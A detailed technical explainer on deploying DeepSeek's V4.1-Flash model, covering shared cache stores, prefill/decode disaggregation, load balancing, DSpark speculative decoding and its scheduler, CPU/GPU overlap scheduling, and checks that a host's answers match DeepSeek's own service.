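Operators can share a cache among many machines using Mooncake, an open-source project that started as the serving system for the Kimi chatbot. It includes a cache store and software for moving caches quickly between machines. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, list vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's Dynamo among the projects that use Mooncake or have worked with it.

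*DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, by the software company Alauda, describes a test of a shared cache store with conversations of about 17,500 input tokens. When each chip group could use only its own cache, the system reused about 41% of the input. With a shared Mooncake store, it reused about 84%, which cut the prefill work per request from roughly 10,300 tokens to 2,800. The test used V4-Flash, so an operator should confirm that Mooncake handles the shared layers of V4.1-Flash correctly. The same applies to LMCache, another open-source cache store, which vLLM's guide to V4.1-Flash does not mention.

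When the cache store is failing, the hit rate falls and users wait longer for the first token, but the answers stay correct, no error messages appear, and later tokens arrive at the usual speed. Even a small drop in the hit rate adds a lot of prefill work. At DeepSeek's 97.2% hit rate, a request of 98,000 tokens has about 2,700 new tokens to prefill. At 90%, it would have 9,800, so the operator would need 3.6 times as many prefill chips. DeepSeek's launch prices also reflected the difference, at $0.003 per million cached input tokens and $0.15 per million uncached ones outside peak hours, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

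Lookups can fail even when the store works correctly. If an application puts the current time at the top of every prompt, no two prompts begin with the same tokens, so nothing after the time matches. Fingerprints can also change when a server restarts, and the server then can't find anything already on the disk. vLLM's developers prevented this in their test by giving the Python setting PYTHONHASHSEED a fixed value.

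### Disaggregation

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate machines, so a long prompt can't interrupt other users' answers, and the company can add prefill chips without buying more decode chips. But every request has to move between machines partway through, and DeepInfer doesn't include the software that coordinates the move.

The small cache makes the transfer much faster. The global KV of a 98,000-token request is 87 MB, which a 400-gigabit network card can send in less than 2 milliseconds. With Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for the same request would be 12.8 GB and would fully occupy the card for about a quarter of a second.

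vLLM's guide describes two ways to fill this gap. The simpler one uses four GB200 chips for prefill and four for decode, with a vLLM router in front and Nvidia's NIXL library to transfer the cache. Its developers have run this layout with text only, so an operator whose users send images has more testing to do.

The larger one uses Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for coordinating many inference engines. The table lists some of the layouts tested with simulated users, who send requests like those from coding agents.

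| Chips | Simulated users | Prefill chips | Decode chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 256 | 4 | 8 |
| B300 | 1,280 | 6 | 8 |
| B300 | 3,584 | 10 | 8 |
| GB300 | 3,018 | 12 | 32 |
| GB300 | 9,888 | 24 | 16 |
| GB300 | 10,888 | 32 | 32 |

Disaggregation is evidently possible with 12 chips, far fewer than the 128 that DeepSeek describes as the smallest efficient deployment. In the layout with 3,584 users, the eight decode chips handle at most 1,344 requests at a time, while the other users wait for a tool, for prefill or for a free place. The right ratio also depends on how fast the answers have to be. The layout with 9,888 users has half as many decode chips as the one with 10,888, so each chip handles far more requests and each user gets tokens more slowly.

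Other companies also combine vLLM with Dynamo. *Inference Serving Configurations*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists the firm's own setup for running the model this way. Its settings for the decode machines turn SWA Bounded Replay off. Anyone who copies those settings to the prefill machines would lose the saving from the shorter prefill.

llm-d, an open-source project for running vLLM on large clusters, does the same kind of work as Dynamo. vLLM's guide to this model doesn't cover it, so operators should try it on a small scale first.

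When the balance between prefill and decode machines is wrong, one group sits idle while the other has a queue. If decode machines are idle and users wait a long time for the first token, the prefill group is too small or the cache hit rate has dropped. An operator should check the hit rate first, because buying prefill chips to make up for a broken cache store is expensive. If the first token arrives promptly but the second is slow, the decode machines are probably full or the cache transfer to them is slow.

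Transfers can also fail. When this happens, the Dynamo layouts report an error to the user. vLLM can instead have the decode machine compute the missing cache, which saves the request but slows down other requests on that machine.

### Load balancing across replicas

If an agent's first 20 steps ran on one replica, or copy of the model, the other replicas don't have its cache. Sending step 21 to another replica because it has the shortest queue would therefore mean a long prefill.

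DeepSeek's storage design eases this conflict. Global KV is in a file system that all the machines share, and the windows are in a shared memory pool, so in principle any prefill machine can continue any session after a short read. The balancer can then give more weight to queues.

Without a shared store, an operator has to keep each session on the same replica. Some of the layouts in vLLM's guide do this with consistent hashing, where the router computes a number from the session's identifier and uses it to pick a replica. With this method, going from 10 replicas to 11 moves only about 9% of the sessions. If the router instead divided the number by the count of replicas and used the remainder, about 91% of the sessions would move, and most of their caches would be useless.

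Dynamo can route requests more precisely because each vLLM engine publishes a message when it stores or deletes part of a cache. Dynamo uses these messages to estimate how much of a new prompt each engine has already cached. In the layouts for B300 and GB300, Dynamo also keeps a session on the same prefill engine for up to four hours, and each prefill chip has 70 to 80 GiB of main memory for caches that no longer fit on the chip. At the rate implied by vLLM's H200 figures, 70 GiB holds about 300 sessions of 119,000 tokens each.

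Bad load balancing is easy to miss because the averages can look normal. The median user gets quick answers while the slowest 1% wait many times as long, and one replica has a queue while another has spare capacity. Keeping each session on one replica can be enough to cause this if several heavy users land on the same one. A sudden drop in the cache hit rate right after the number of replicas changes suggests a problem with the router rather than the cache store.

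Operators can already use these tools with vLLM, but using them with DeepInfer is harder. Dynamo needs an engine that accepts requests over a network, reports what is in its cache and transfers the cache on request. Park found no server for inference requests in DeepInfer, so a company that wants to run DeepSeek's engine behind Dynamo's router would have to write one, and probably much of the connection to the cache.

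## Generating several tokens per step with speculative decoding

Decoding one token per step leaves much of a chip's computing power unused unless the batch is very large. Speculative decoding uses that spare power to generate several tokens per step. DeepInfer includes DSpark, a version that DeepSeek developed with Peking University. Jiang (2026) reported in *Faster AI, lower costs* that DSpark was published in late June 2026.

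### Drafting and checking

A small draft model proposes the next few tokens. The main model processes all the proposals in one pass, much as it processes a prompt, and calculates the probability that it would have produced each one. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own, called the bonus token. With five proposals, a step yields between one and six tokens.

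If the main model gives a proposed token $x$ the probability $p_t(x)$ and the draft model gave it $p_d(x)$, the main model accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_t(x)}{p_d(x)}\right)$$

Suppose a user asks for a favour. The main model would begin its reply with "of" (as in "of course") 70% of the time and with "no" (as in "no problem") 30% of the time, but the draft model proposes each word half the time. The main model always accepts "of", because 0.7/0.5 is more than 1. It accepts "no" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so it rejects 40% of the "no" drafts, which is 20% of all drafts. It replaces each rejected "no" with "of", which the draft model proposes too rarely. "Of" therefore comes out 50% + 20% = 70% of the time, exactly as it would without a draft model. Unlike SWA Bounded Replay, speculative decoding involves no approximation.

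The average time per token is

$$L = \frac{T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{verify}}}{\tau}$$

where $T_{\text{draft}}$ is the time to make the proposals, $T_{\text{verify}}$ the time to check them, and $\tau$ the average number of tokens per step, including the bonus token. If drafting takes 2 ms, checking takes 22 ms and a step yields 3.45 tokens, each token takes about 7 ms. Plain decoding at 20 ms per step would be almost three times as slow.

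### How DSpark drafts five tokens in one pass

Many draft models generate one token at a time. Each extra token adds to $T_{\text{draft}}$, so these models have to be very small. Parallel draft models produce the whole draft in a single pass, so they can have more layers, but they predict each position without conditioning on the token chosen for the previous position. If "of" and "no" are equally likely at the first position, and "course" and "problem" at the second, half of the drafts will be "of problem" or "no course".

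DSpark uses a parallel draft model and then corrects its output. In V4.1-Flash, the draft model has three layers, compared with the main model's 40, and attends to a window of 128 tokens. It can predict well despite its small size because it starts from the main model's intermediate results. In one pass, it scores every token in the vocabulary at each of five positions.

A small component called the Markov head then goes through the positions in order and adjusts the scores. If $U_k(v)$ is the draft model's score for token $v$ at position $k$, and $x_{k-1}$ is the token just before it, the new score is

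$$U_k(v) + B(x_{k-1}, v)$$

Once DSpark has picked "of", $B$ raises the score of "course" and lowers that of "problem". For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full table of $B$ would need 10 billion entries. DSpark approximates it with two lists of 256 numbers per token, or about 51 million numbers. Cheng and colleagues found that this extra stage lengthened a step by at most 1.3% at a batch size of 128. A version they tested that used the whole draft, rather than just the previous token, got only slightly more tokens accepted.

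DeepSeek pretrains the main model first, then trains this draft model without changing the main one. Developers can therefore add DSpark to a finished model, and several have.

### Choosing how many tokens to check

A third component, the confidence head, estimates the chance that the main model will accept each proposed token if it has accepted all the earlier ones. If the five estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the third token's overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, because it can be accepted only if the first two are. Adding up the overall chances of all five tokens, plus one for the bonus token, gives the average number of tokens per step.

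The table shows the effect on two hypothetical servers, one quiet and one busy. A step takes 20 ms on both, including drafting. Checking one more proposal per user adds 0.2 ms on the quiet server and 4 ms on the busy one.

| Proposals checked | Chance that the last one survives | Average tokens per step | Tokens per second per user, quiet | Tokens per second per user, busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
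| 0 | – | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.90 | 94 | 79 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.62 | 128 | 94 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.12 | 152 | 98 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.38 | 162 | 94 |
| 5 | 8% | 3.45 | 164 | 86 |

Checking three proposals instead of five cuts the number of checks by 40% but the tokens per step by only 9%. The quiet server should still check all five, because the last two add almost no time. On the busy server, checking three makes everyone's answers 13% faster.

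In DeepSeek's layout, speculation can push a server to the point where arithmetic limits it. With 64 requests per chip in an EP64 group, each expert receives about 64 tokens per step without speculation, well below the roughly 280 at which arithmetic starts to limit a B200. Checking five proposed tokens per request raises the number per expert to 384, which is past that point. Checking three raises it to 256, which is still below it.

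A smaller installation has more room to check drafted tokens. For the company with 400 requests on eight B200s, each expert would receive only about 38 tokens per step even if every proposal were checked. If its drafts were accepted as often as those in the example, its limit of 118 tokens per second for each agent could rise to as much as 400, though the time spent drafting would reduce that.

When a mixture-of-experts model has only one or two users, each extra token may require the chip to read additional experts. *AdaSpark* (Liu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured the slowdown on a model with 32 experts per layer, where processing eight tokens at once took 1.64 times as long as processing two. On a small model without experts, processing 16 tokens took only 11% longer than processing two.

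DSpark's scheduler decides how many proposals to check for each request by considering the whole batch at once. When the engine starts, it measures how many steps per second it can run at each batch size. During decoding, the scheduler ranks the proposals from all requests by their overall chance of being accepted. It adds them to the batch in that order, each time multiplying the expected number of tokens by the steps per second, and stops where the product is highest. A request for code might have five proposals checked while a request for a poem in the same batch has one.

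This calculation needs accurate probabilities. If the confidence head gives tokens a 90% chance of acceptance but the main model accepts them only 80% of the time, the scheduler will check too many tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that the raw estimates were too optimistic, with an average error of 3% to 8%. They correct the estimates one position at a time using separate test data, which reduces the error to about 1%.

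The scheduler could also distort the answers if it used later draft tokens to decide whether to check an earlier one. Suppose the draft begins with "of" half the time and "no" the other half, while the main model would choose "of" 70% of the time. If the scheduler checked "of" because a confident continuation followed, but skipped the check for "no", the main model would accept every "of" and choose afresh whenever the draft began with "no". "Of" would then appear 50% + 35% = 85% of the time instead of 70%. DeepSeek avoids this by setting the total number of checks from confidence estimates made two steps earlier, before the current proposals exist. This also lets the engine prepare a step before the previous step's token count is available.

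### What DeepSeek measured

Cheng and colleagues first tested only the quality of the drafts. They switched off the scheduler, so the main model checked all seven proposals at every step. They compared DSpark with two earlier draft models, Eagle3, which writes its drafts one token at a time, and DFlash, which writes them in parallel. They trained all three on the same data. The table gives the average number of tokens per step for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

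| Task | Eagle3 | DFlash | DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.56 | 4.80 | 5.57 |
| Code | 3.87 | 4.44 | 5.12 |
| Chat | 2.40 | 2.95 | 3.49 |

Across three sizes of Qwen3, DSpark produced 27% to 31% more tokens per step than Eagle3 and 16% to 18% more than DFlash. On Google's Gemma4-12B, its lead over Eagle3 was only about 7%, based on the paper's scores.

DSpark combines DFlash's depth with some of Eagle3's ability to use the tokens already drafted, which the Markov head provides. The acceptance rates at each position show why this combination works. In chat, the main model accepted DFlash's first token 72% of the time and Eagle3's 53% of the time, because DFlash has five layers and Eagle3 has one. Further into the draft, Eagle3's rate rose to 74% while DFlash's fell to 63%, because only Eagle3 used the tokens it had already picked to choose the next one.

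DeepSeek then compared DSpark with its previous draft method, MTP-1, on live traffic to the preview versions of the V4 models. MTP-1 proposed a single token per step. DeepSeek had limited it to one because always checking three or five lowered total throughput when the service was busy. At equal throughput, DSpark generated each user's answer 60% to 85% faster on V4-Flash and 57% to 78% faster on V4-Pro.

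Operators can also use the gain to serve more people. When DeepSeek required at least 80 tokens per second for every V4-Flash user, DSpark raised total throughput by 51%. At 120 tokens per second the increase was 661%, but MTP-1 could barely reach that speed and served very few users at once. The paper warns against reading the larger figure as a typical speedup.

### Why the gain reported for DeepInfer is much smaller

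DeepSeek gives much lower figures for DeepInfer. Riley reports that DSpark's selective checking cuts the number of draft tokens checked per step by about 30%, and that DeepSeek estimates a 4% to 7% throughput gain at its production load.

The 60% to 85% gain is in how fast each user's answer appears, and it compares all of DSpark with MTP-1, which proposed one token. The 4% to 7% gain in the whole system's output appears to reflect only the benefit of checking the likeliest proposals instead of all five. Most of DSpark's advantage over MTP-1 comes from longer and better drafts, which a system that checks every proposal would also have.

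Checking 30% fewer proposed tokens shortens a step by less than 30%. The main model must also process one other token per request, so going from 5 proposals to 3.5 reduces the batch from 6 tokens per request to 4.5, or by 25%. The draft model also still produces all five proposals. Some of the skipped proposals would have been right, and if every request had the odds in the example, skipping them would reduce the output per step by about 6%. Steps would then have to be 9% to 12% shorter to produce DeepSeek's 4% to 7% gain in output speed, which is plausible.

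A throughput gain of 4% to 7% cuts chip time per token by about 4% to 6.5%. The larger figures matter only to operators who would otherwise use a one-token method. Operators who already run DSpark in vLLM or SGLang should expect little further gain from this feature in DeepInfer.

### Tests outside DeepSeek

Developers of both frameworks have tested DSpark on DeepSeek's models. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) compares DSpark with multi-token prediction and plain decoding, running V4-Flash on four H200s with batches of 1 to 256 requests. DSpark gave the best combination of throughput and speed per user at every batch size. However, the test used school mathematics questions, which are among the easiest text to draft.

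LMSYS also tested selective checking separately and found that it made no difference with a single request, helped as the batch grew, and helped more when the main model rejected more proposals. In a mixed batch, the scheduler checked an average of 5.24 tokens per step for school mathematics, 3.78 for difficult chat questions and 2.91 for poetry. LMSYS describes the scheduler as a first version, and its estimates of step time may not fully account for long contexts.

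Engineers from Red Hat and Nvidia ran a similar test for vLLM (2026), with V4-Pro on eight B300s and up to 256 requests at once. The main model accepted the first proposed token more than 70% of the time and the seventh less than 10%. Selective checking performed as well as long drafts under light load and as well as short drafts under heavy load, so operators no longer had to pick a length in advance. This version of the feature did not work with LoRA, a common way of customising a model with small add-on weights, or with requests for the probabilities of output tokens.

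Neither test used V4.1-Flash or DeepInfer, so they support the method rather than DeepSeek's figure of 4% to 7%. Both show results mainly as charts, but *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) gives numbers for a separate test of DSpark with fixed drafts. When the model always chose its most likely token, DSpark was 3.6 times as fast as plain decoding with one request and 2.9 to 3.1 times as fast with 16 or 32. The number of tokens per step stayed at about 5.2, which shows that the drafts didn't get worse. The speedup shrank because checking them took longer.

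China Telecom has also adopted DSpark, for a 285-billion-parameter model designed for Huawei's Ascend chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that speculative decoding raised decoding throughput by a factor of 2.67 to 3.77. The company evaluated parts of the model's design by simulation, so this range is only a rough guide to the gain an operator would get from DeepInfer on the Ascend 950.

### Later extensions

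Coding assistants often repeat most of a file and change a few lines. For such text, copying earlier tokens can work better than predicting new ones. In *Hybrid Spark*, Ranjan and Venkitesh (2026) of the AI company Cohere added a copying method to DSpark in vLLM. The method looks for an earlier passage that matches the latest 5 to 15 tokens and proposes up to 15 tokens that followed it. At each step, the system uses whichever draft, copied or predicted, is expected to yield more accepted tokens relative to the work of checking them.

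On code editing, this gave 1.10 to 1.62 times DSpark's throughput with four requests at once and 1.04 to 1.27 times with 128. On chat, where there is little to copy, throughput stayed between 97% and 101% of DSpark's. With four requests, the gain was around 60% when the model copied nearly everything and 3% to 12% when it rewrote heavily. These tests used models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the gain on V4.1-Flash could differ.

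DSpark drafts a single chain of tokens, so one wrong token near the start makes the rest useless. *From Chains to Trees* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a tree by using the Markov head to continue several likely tokens at each position, without retraining the draft model. On DeepSeek's published draft models for Qwen3, the speedup over plain decoding was 3.1% to 29.5% higher than with DSpark's chain.

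That gain may disappear in a busy service. The trees contained up to 32 tokens per request, and Li and colleagues left the scheduler off. With trees of that size, each expert in an EP64 group with 64 requests per chip would receive about 2,000 tokens per step, some seven times what a B200 can process while it reads the parameters. *AdaSpark* addresses this problem by adjusting the size of the tree to how long checks take and how often the main model accepts each kind of proposal, both of which it learns during use. Liu and colleagues report decoding 1.5 to 3.1 times as fast as with DSpark in llama.cpp, a framework popular on personal computers. Part of that speedup came from their faster engine. Within the same engine, decoding with the new scheduler was 1.17 to 1.52 times as fast as always drafting three tokens.

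*DLoop* (2026) runs the draft model's layers repeatedly to improve its proposals. With Qwen3-8B in SGLang, this increased DSpark's throughput at low load, but only up to 16 simultaneous requests. An operator running a few agents on one machine has more to gain from such methods than DeepSeek, whose chips have less computing power to spare.

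## Preparing the next step while the chips are computing

Before the engine can start each new decode step, the machine's central processing unit (CPU) must read the new tokens from the GPU, check which answers have ended, give their places to waiting requests and reserve cache space. It must also write the lists that the kernels use to find each request's cache. In a simple engine, the GPU is idle while the CPU does this.

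The idle time matters more as the GPU's work gets faster. Leiphone points out that kernels such as DeepGEMM and FlashMLA keep shortening the GPU's part of a step, so the CPU's part takes up a growing share of the step's total time.

Suppose a step needs 20 ms of GPU work and 4 ms of CPU work. In sequence, it takes 24 ms, and the GPU is idle for a sixth of the time. If the CPU does its part while the GPU is busy, the step takes 20 ms, and the same chips produce 20% more tokens. With $G$ for the GPU's time and $C$ for the CPU's,

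$$T_{\text{in sequence}} = G + C, \qquad T_{\text{overlapped}} = \max(G,\ C)$$

| GPU work | CPU work | Step in sequence | Step with overlap | Gain in throughput | GPU idle despite overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 4 ms | 24 ms | 20 ms | 20% | 0% |
| 10 ms | 4 ms | 14 ms | 10 ms | 40% | 0% |
| 4 ms | 4 ms | 8 ms | 4 ms | 100% | 0% |
| 2 ms | 4 ms | 6 ms | 4 ms | 50% | 50% |

DeepSeek's B200s are probably close to the second row. With 64 requests per chip, each user gets about 280 tokens per second, so a step that yields three tokens takes about 11 ms.

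*Unlocking Asynchronicity in Continuous Batching* describes a 300.6-second run of an 8-billion-parameter model, with 32 requests at once, in which the GPU was idle 24% of the time. Removing the idle time would cut the run to about 228 seconds and raise throughput by 32%.

### How the CPU gets one step ahead

DeepInfer removes the wait with what it calls a zero-overhead batch scheduler. While the GPU computes one step, the CPU prepares the next and handles the results of an earlier one. In the simplest case, the work lines up like this:

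| GPU computes | CPU handles results of | CPU prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | Step 9 | Step 11 |
| Step 11 | Step 10 | Step 12 |
| Step 12 | Step 11 | Step 13 |

Step 11 still needs the tokens from step 10, because each new token depends on the ones before it. But those tokens are already in the GPU's memory, so the GPU can read them without waiting for the CPU. The CPU only has to submit step 11's instructions early. On Nvidia chips, the instructions wait in queues called streams, and markers called events hold back each piece of work until the work it depends on is done. DeepInfer keeps a record of each unfinished step, including its batch, results and events, so the CPU can process it later.

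The beginning and end of a run need separate treatment. At the start, the CPU has no earlier results to process. When the GPU stops, the last results are still unprocessed, so DeepInfer processes them to complete the final answers.

Because of this timing, the scheduler uses DSpark confidence estimates that are two steps old. When the CPU prepares step 11, the newest estimates available are from step 9.

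### When a sequence's length is still unknown

Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens in its cache and the GPU is checking three proposed tokens. The request will grow by one to four tokens, depending on how many the main model accepts. The CPU has to prepare the next step before it has the result. If the CPU used the old length of 1,000, attention would miss the newest tokens, and the model would place later ones at the wrong positions.

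DeepInfer counts the tokens in flight, meaning those it has sent to the GPU whose results the CPU hasn't yet recorded. The scheduler includes these tokens when it checks whether a request fits in memory, and it reserves cache space for them. Otherwise, the GPU could run out of space partway through the work.

With V4.1-Flash, reserving space for six tokens for each of 64 requests takes only about 0.3 MB of global KV. Attention still requires the true length, which the GPU fills in itself.

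### When requests change places in the batch

For example, step 10 might contain requests A, B and C, in that order. While the GPU computes it, the CPU finds that B's answer already ended in step 9. The CPU drops B from step 11 and adds a new request, D, so the order becomes A, C, D. C's latest tokens are in third place in the results of step 10, but step 11 needs them in second place.

DeepInfer therefore gives the GPU a map from the new order to the old one. In this example, the map contains 1, 3 and a marker for a new request. A small kernel uses the map to look up how many tokens the main model accepted for each request. It then corrects the query length (the number of tokens the step processes for that request) and the key length (the number of tokens attention can read). Without the right map, C's answer could continue from B's tokens.

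The engine corrects the lengths on the GPU because sending the accepted lengths to the CPU and waiting for corrected ones would bring back the delay that the scheduler is meant to remove. This also makes it easier to use CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph is a recording of many kernel launches that the GPU can replay with a single command. The recording has fixed dimensions, so DeepInfer tracks the space the recording provides separately from the real length of each request.

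Other frameworks handle this in similar ways. For DeepSeek's V4 models, SGLang gives each recorded graph only the active requests, their current lengths and the locations for new cache entries, according to LMSYS. Kernels inside the graph compute the rest. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* instead gives each request a fixed row in a table until the request ends. Each step collects the rows it needs in its own order, so the engine doesn't have to rearrange the table when requests start or end.

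### When the GPU still needs a finished request's memory

In an engine that works in sequence, the CPU can free B's cache as soon as B's answer ends. With overlap, the GPU is still computing step 10, which includes B. If the CPU gave B's cache space to D immediately, the two requests could overwrite or read each other's data.

DeepInfer delays the release by putting B's records and B's claim on the cache blocks in a queue, which it clears at a fixed point in a later step. If the GPU is still copying some of this data, the engine waits for the event that marks the end of the copy. B's memory stays occupied for a few hundredths of a second longer, which should matter only when the cache is almost full.

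A similar problem arises when the engine pauses a request to make room for others. The GPU may already have started a step for that request, and the results arrive after the pause. DeepInfer must not use them to update the request's old token count or cache position, because the engine may have rescheduled the request by then.

B's part of step 10 is wasted work. *NanoFlow* (2024), a paper on a research system that also schedules ahead, puts this waste at less than 1%, because typical answers are more than 100 tokens long. Speculative decoding increases the share, since each answer takes fewer steps. The median coding-agent step in the TraceLab study produced 214 tokens, which would take about 71 decode steps at three tokens per step. One extra decode step would add 1.4% to that request's work. *Asynchronous Scheduling*, part of Huawei's documentation for its MindIE inference engine, also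 warns that finished requests use up computing power and memory this way.

### When the CPU can't keep up

Overlap can hide the CPU's work only while the GPU is busy. If each step takes the CPU 4 ms and the GPU 2 ms, the GPU sits idle for 2 ms per step. Leiphone therefore describes "zero overhead" as a goal rather than a guarantee.

This is most likely with a small model on a fast chip. *How to control number of CPUs used for GPU inference?*, a thread on the vLLM forum, puts the GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 at about 5 ms. V4.1-Flash is much larger, but splitting it across many chips also shortens each step.

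An operator who adds the API server that DeepInfer lacks can make the problem worse, because the server also needs CPU time to turn tokens back into text and stream the answers. If it shares CPU cores with the scheduler, each step takes longer to prepare. In a large expert-parallel group, one overloaded machine can delay all the others.

A profiler, which records what the CPU and GPU are doing over time, shows this most clearly. On Nvidia hardware, engineers often use Nsight Systems. LMSYS's *SGLang v0.4* (2024) shows a profile of five consecutive decode steps with no idle time between them. If the CPU is too slow, the GPU's timeline has a gap before each step, while the CPU's timeline shows the scheduler still running. If the GPU is waiting for other chips, its timeline usually shows a communication kernel running longer than normal instead of a gap.

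A simpler test is to give the engine more or faster CPU cores and change nothing else. If throughput rises, the CPU was probably the bottleneck. In that case, faster GPUs would only sit idle longer between steps.

### Where the idea came from

NanoFlow described the basic method in 2024. While the GPU runs one step, the scheduler forms the next batch, and it removes finished requests one step late. SGLang adopted the idea in December 2024, crediting NanoFlow, and called its version a "zero-overhead batch scheduler", a name DeepInfer now also uses. SGLang's scheduler prepares batches with "future tokens", which are placeholders for tokens the GPU has yet to produce.

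vLLM was slower to adopt it. In *Dose vllm V1 support asynchronous scheduling?*, a thread on the project's forum, an early reply said that the team did not plan to add the feature. The scheduling delay was not very significant for models with 8 billion parameters or more, while the code would be complex and would conflict with speculative decoding. The project later changed its mind. *Multimodal Maturity & MoE Refactor*, an outside history of vLLM's releases, says that the feature became the default in version 0.14.0, in January 2026.

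vLLM had added the feature to an engine that was not designed for it, which made the code fragile. Model Runner V2 rebuilt that part of the engine around overlap. Its kernels take the results of speculative decoding directly from the GPU's memory, so the two features no longer conflict.

Neither DeepInfer's basic method nor its combination with speculative decoding is therefore new. But the release gives outsiders DeepSeek's working code for one demanding case, in which the number of checked tokens varies between requests and dozens of chips have to stay synchronized.

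A GPU's speed falls in uneven jumps as the batch grows, so a scheduler that stops at the first drop in throughput may miss a better batch size beyond it. DeepSeek uses the delay to avoid this problem. Its scheduler works from older estimates, which can't bias the output, so it can safely compare all the batch sizes, as Cheng and colleagues explain.

### What the overlap gains

Leiphone describes DeepInfer's scheduler in detail, and Cheng and colleagues discuss the same technique in DeepSeek's V4 service, but neither gives a measured gain from it. The 4% to 7% gain that DeepSeek reports for DeepInfer comes from checking fewer draft tokens, so it doesn't measure the effect of the overlap.

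Other projects have published figures for related changes:

| Framework | Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | New scheduler compared with the previous version | Llama-3.2-3B in the published test commands | 1.1 times the throughput |
| xLLM | Asynchronous scheduling turned on | A 1.5-billion-parameter model | 17% more throughput |
| vLLM | Model Runner V2 compared with the older version | Qwen3-0.6B on one GB200 | 56% more throughput |
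| vLLM | Model Runner V2 compared with the older version | GLM-4.7 on four GB200s, with speculative decoding | 6.3% less time per output token |

These results don't predict DeepInfer's gain. vLLM's 56% test used a tiny model so that the CPU's work would take up much of each step. vLLM's older version could already overlap CPU and GPU work, so both vLLM figures show the benefit of a better design rather than of overlap itself. The GLM-4.7 result is the closest to V4.1-Flash because it comes from a large model with speculative decoding. *Async schedule*, a page in the documentation for xLLM, another open-source engine, also reports that about 200 microseconds of idle time remain between steps, which would be a loss of about 2% on an 11 ms step.

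According to Leiphone, operators can enable the scheduler, so they may be able to measure its effect by running the same prompts with and without it. A company that already uses vLLM or SGLang should expect a much smaller gain from switching to DeepInfer than that test would show, because both already use overlap by default. SGLang has done so since 2024, and vLLM made overlap its default long before version 0.31.0, the first to support V4.1-Flash.

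## Checking that a deployment answers as DeepSeek's own service does

A deployment can run at full speed and still give worse answers than DeepSeek's own service. Hosts of an open-weight model all start from the same parameters, but they choose their own prompt formats, number formats, token selection methods and output limits. A mistake in any of these choices can look like a weakness of the model.

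### How much hosts differ

In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, running it 32 times at each of 11 hosts. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so the model spent less time reasoning than the testers had requested. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3%.

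Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar test of several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The researchers ran it four times per host and found that every model's scores differed between hosts. Many lost points had little to do with the model's reasoning, because some hosts rejected requests over rate limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off below the limit they advertised. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong, so its scores measure reliability as well as accuracy.

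Artificial Analysis (2026) later started an index that compares each host with a reference, the firm's own deployment of the official parameters. The index runs 500 tool-calling questions three times each, and 250 science questions and 25 long-document questions ten times each. A host matches the reference if its score falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval. On tool calling with gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. On the science questions with GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference's score or less.

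Most hosts of DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched the reference, but V4.1-Flash has a different cache design and uses bounded replay, so hosts could make new kinds of mistakes with it.

### Where the differences come from

Tool calls are especially easy to break. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of the Kimi K2 model with about 4,000 requests. The official service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM at first produced only 218. There were three causes:

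- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data format, and the code for that format then appeared in the prompt.
- vLLM's parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output, discarded calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official pattern.

Fixes to the prompt format raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. In most of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the current request didn't offer. Kimi's official service uses structured output to rule out such calls. DeepInfer has this feature too, but operators should first test tool calls without it, because with it on, a badly formatted prompt could produce calls that are valid but wrong.

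Lower numerical precision is harder to spot. Hosts can save memory by storing parameters with fewer bits, and *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's model comparison site, warns that some may do so without telling customers. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), tests that use only the output text don't reliably detect this. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token works much better, but the tester needs a reference deployment.

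Sampling settings also matter. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings explained a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users reported for Kimi. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering.

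Some faults don't show up as errors. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found hosts that returned a success code with an empty answer. Several of the researchers work for the service that supplied the data, which routes requests between hosts, but an operator can easily check for this fault.

### What deepseek-recipe does

An application sends its request as structured data, which includes a description of the tools the model may call and a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. The model can read only a single sequence of tokens, so deepseek-recipe converts the request into that sequence and converts the model's output back into an API response. DeepSeek says deepseek-recipe's logic fully matches the official API, according to Global Times.

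The rules are easy to get wrong. vLLM's converter for the V4 models, for example, removes the model's reasoning from before the latest user message but keeps any reasoning after it. If a host removed all of it, an agent would have to continue after each tool call without the reasoning that led to the call.

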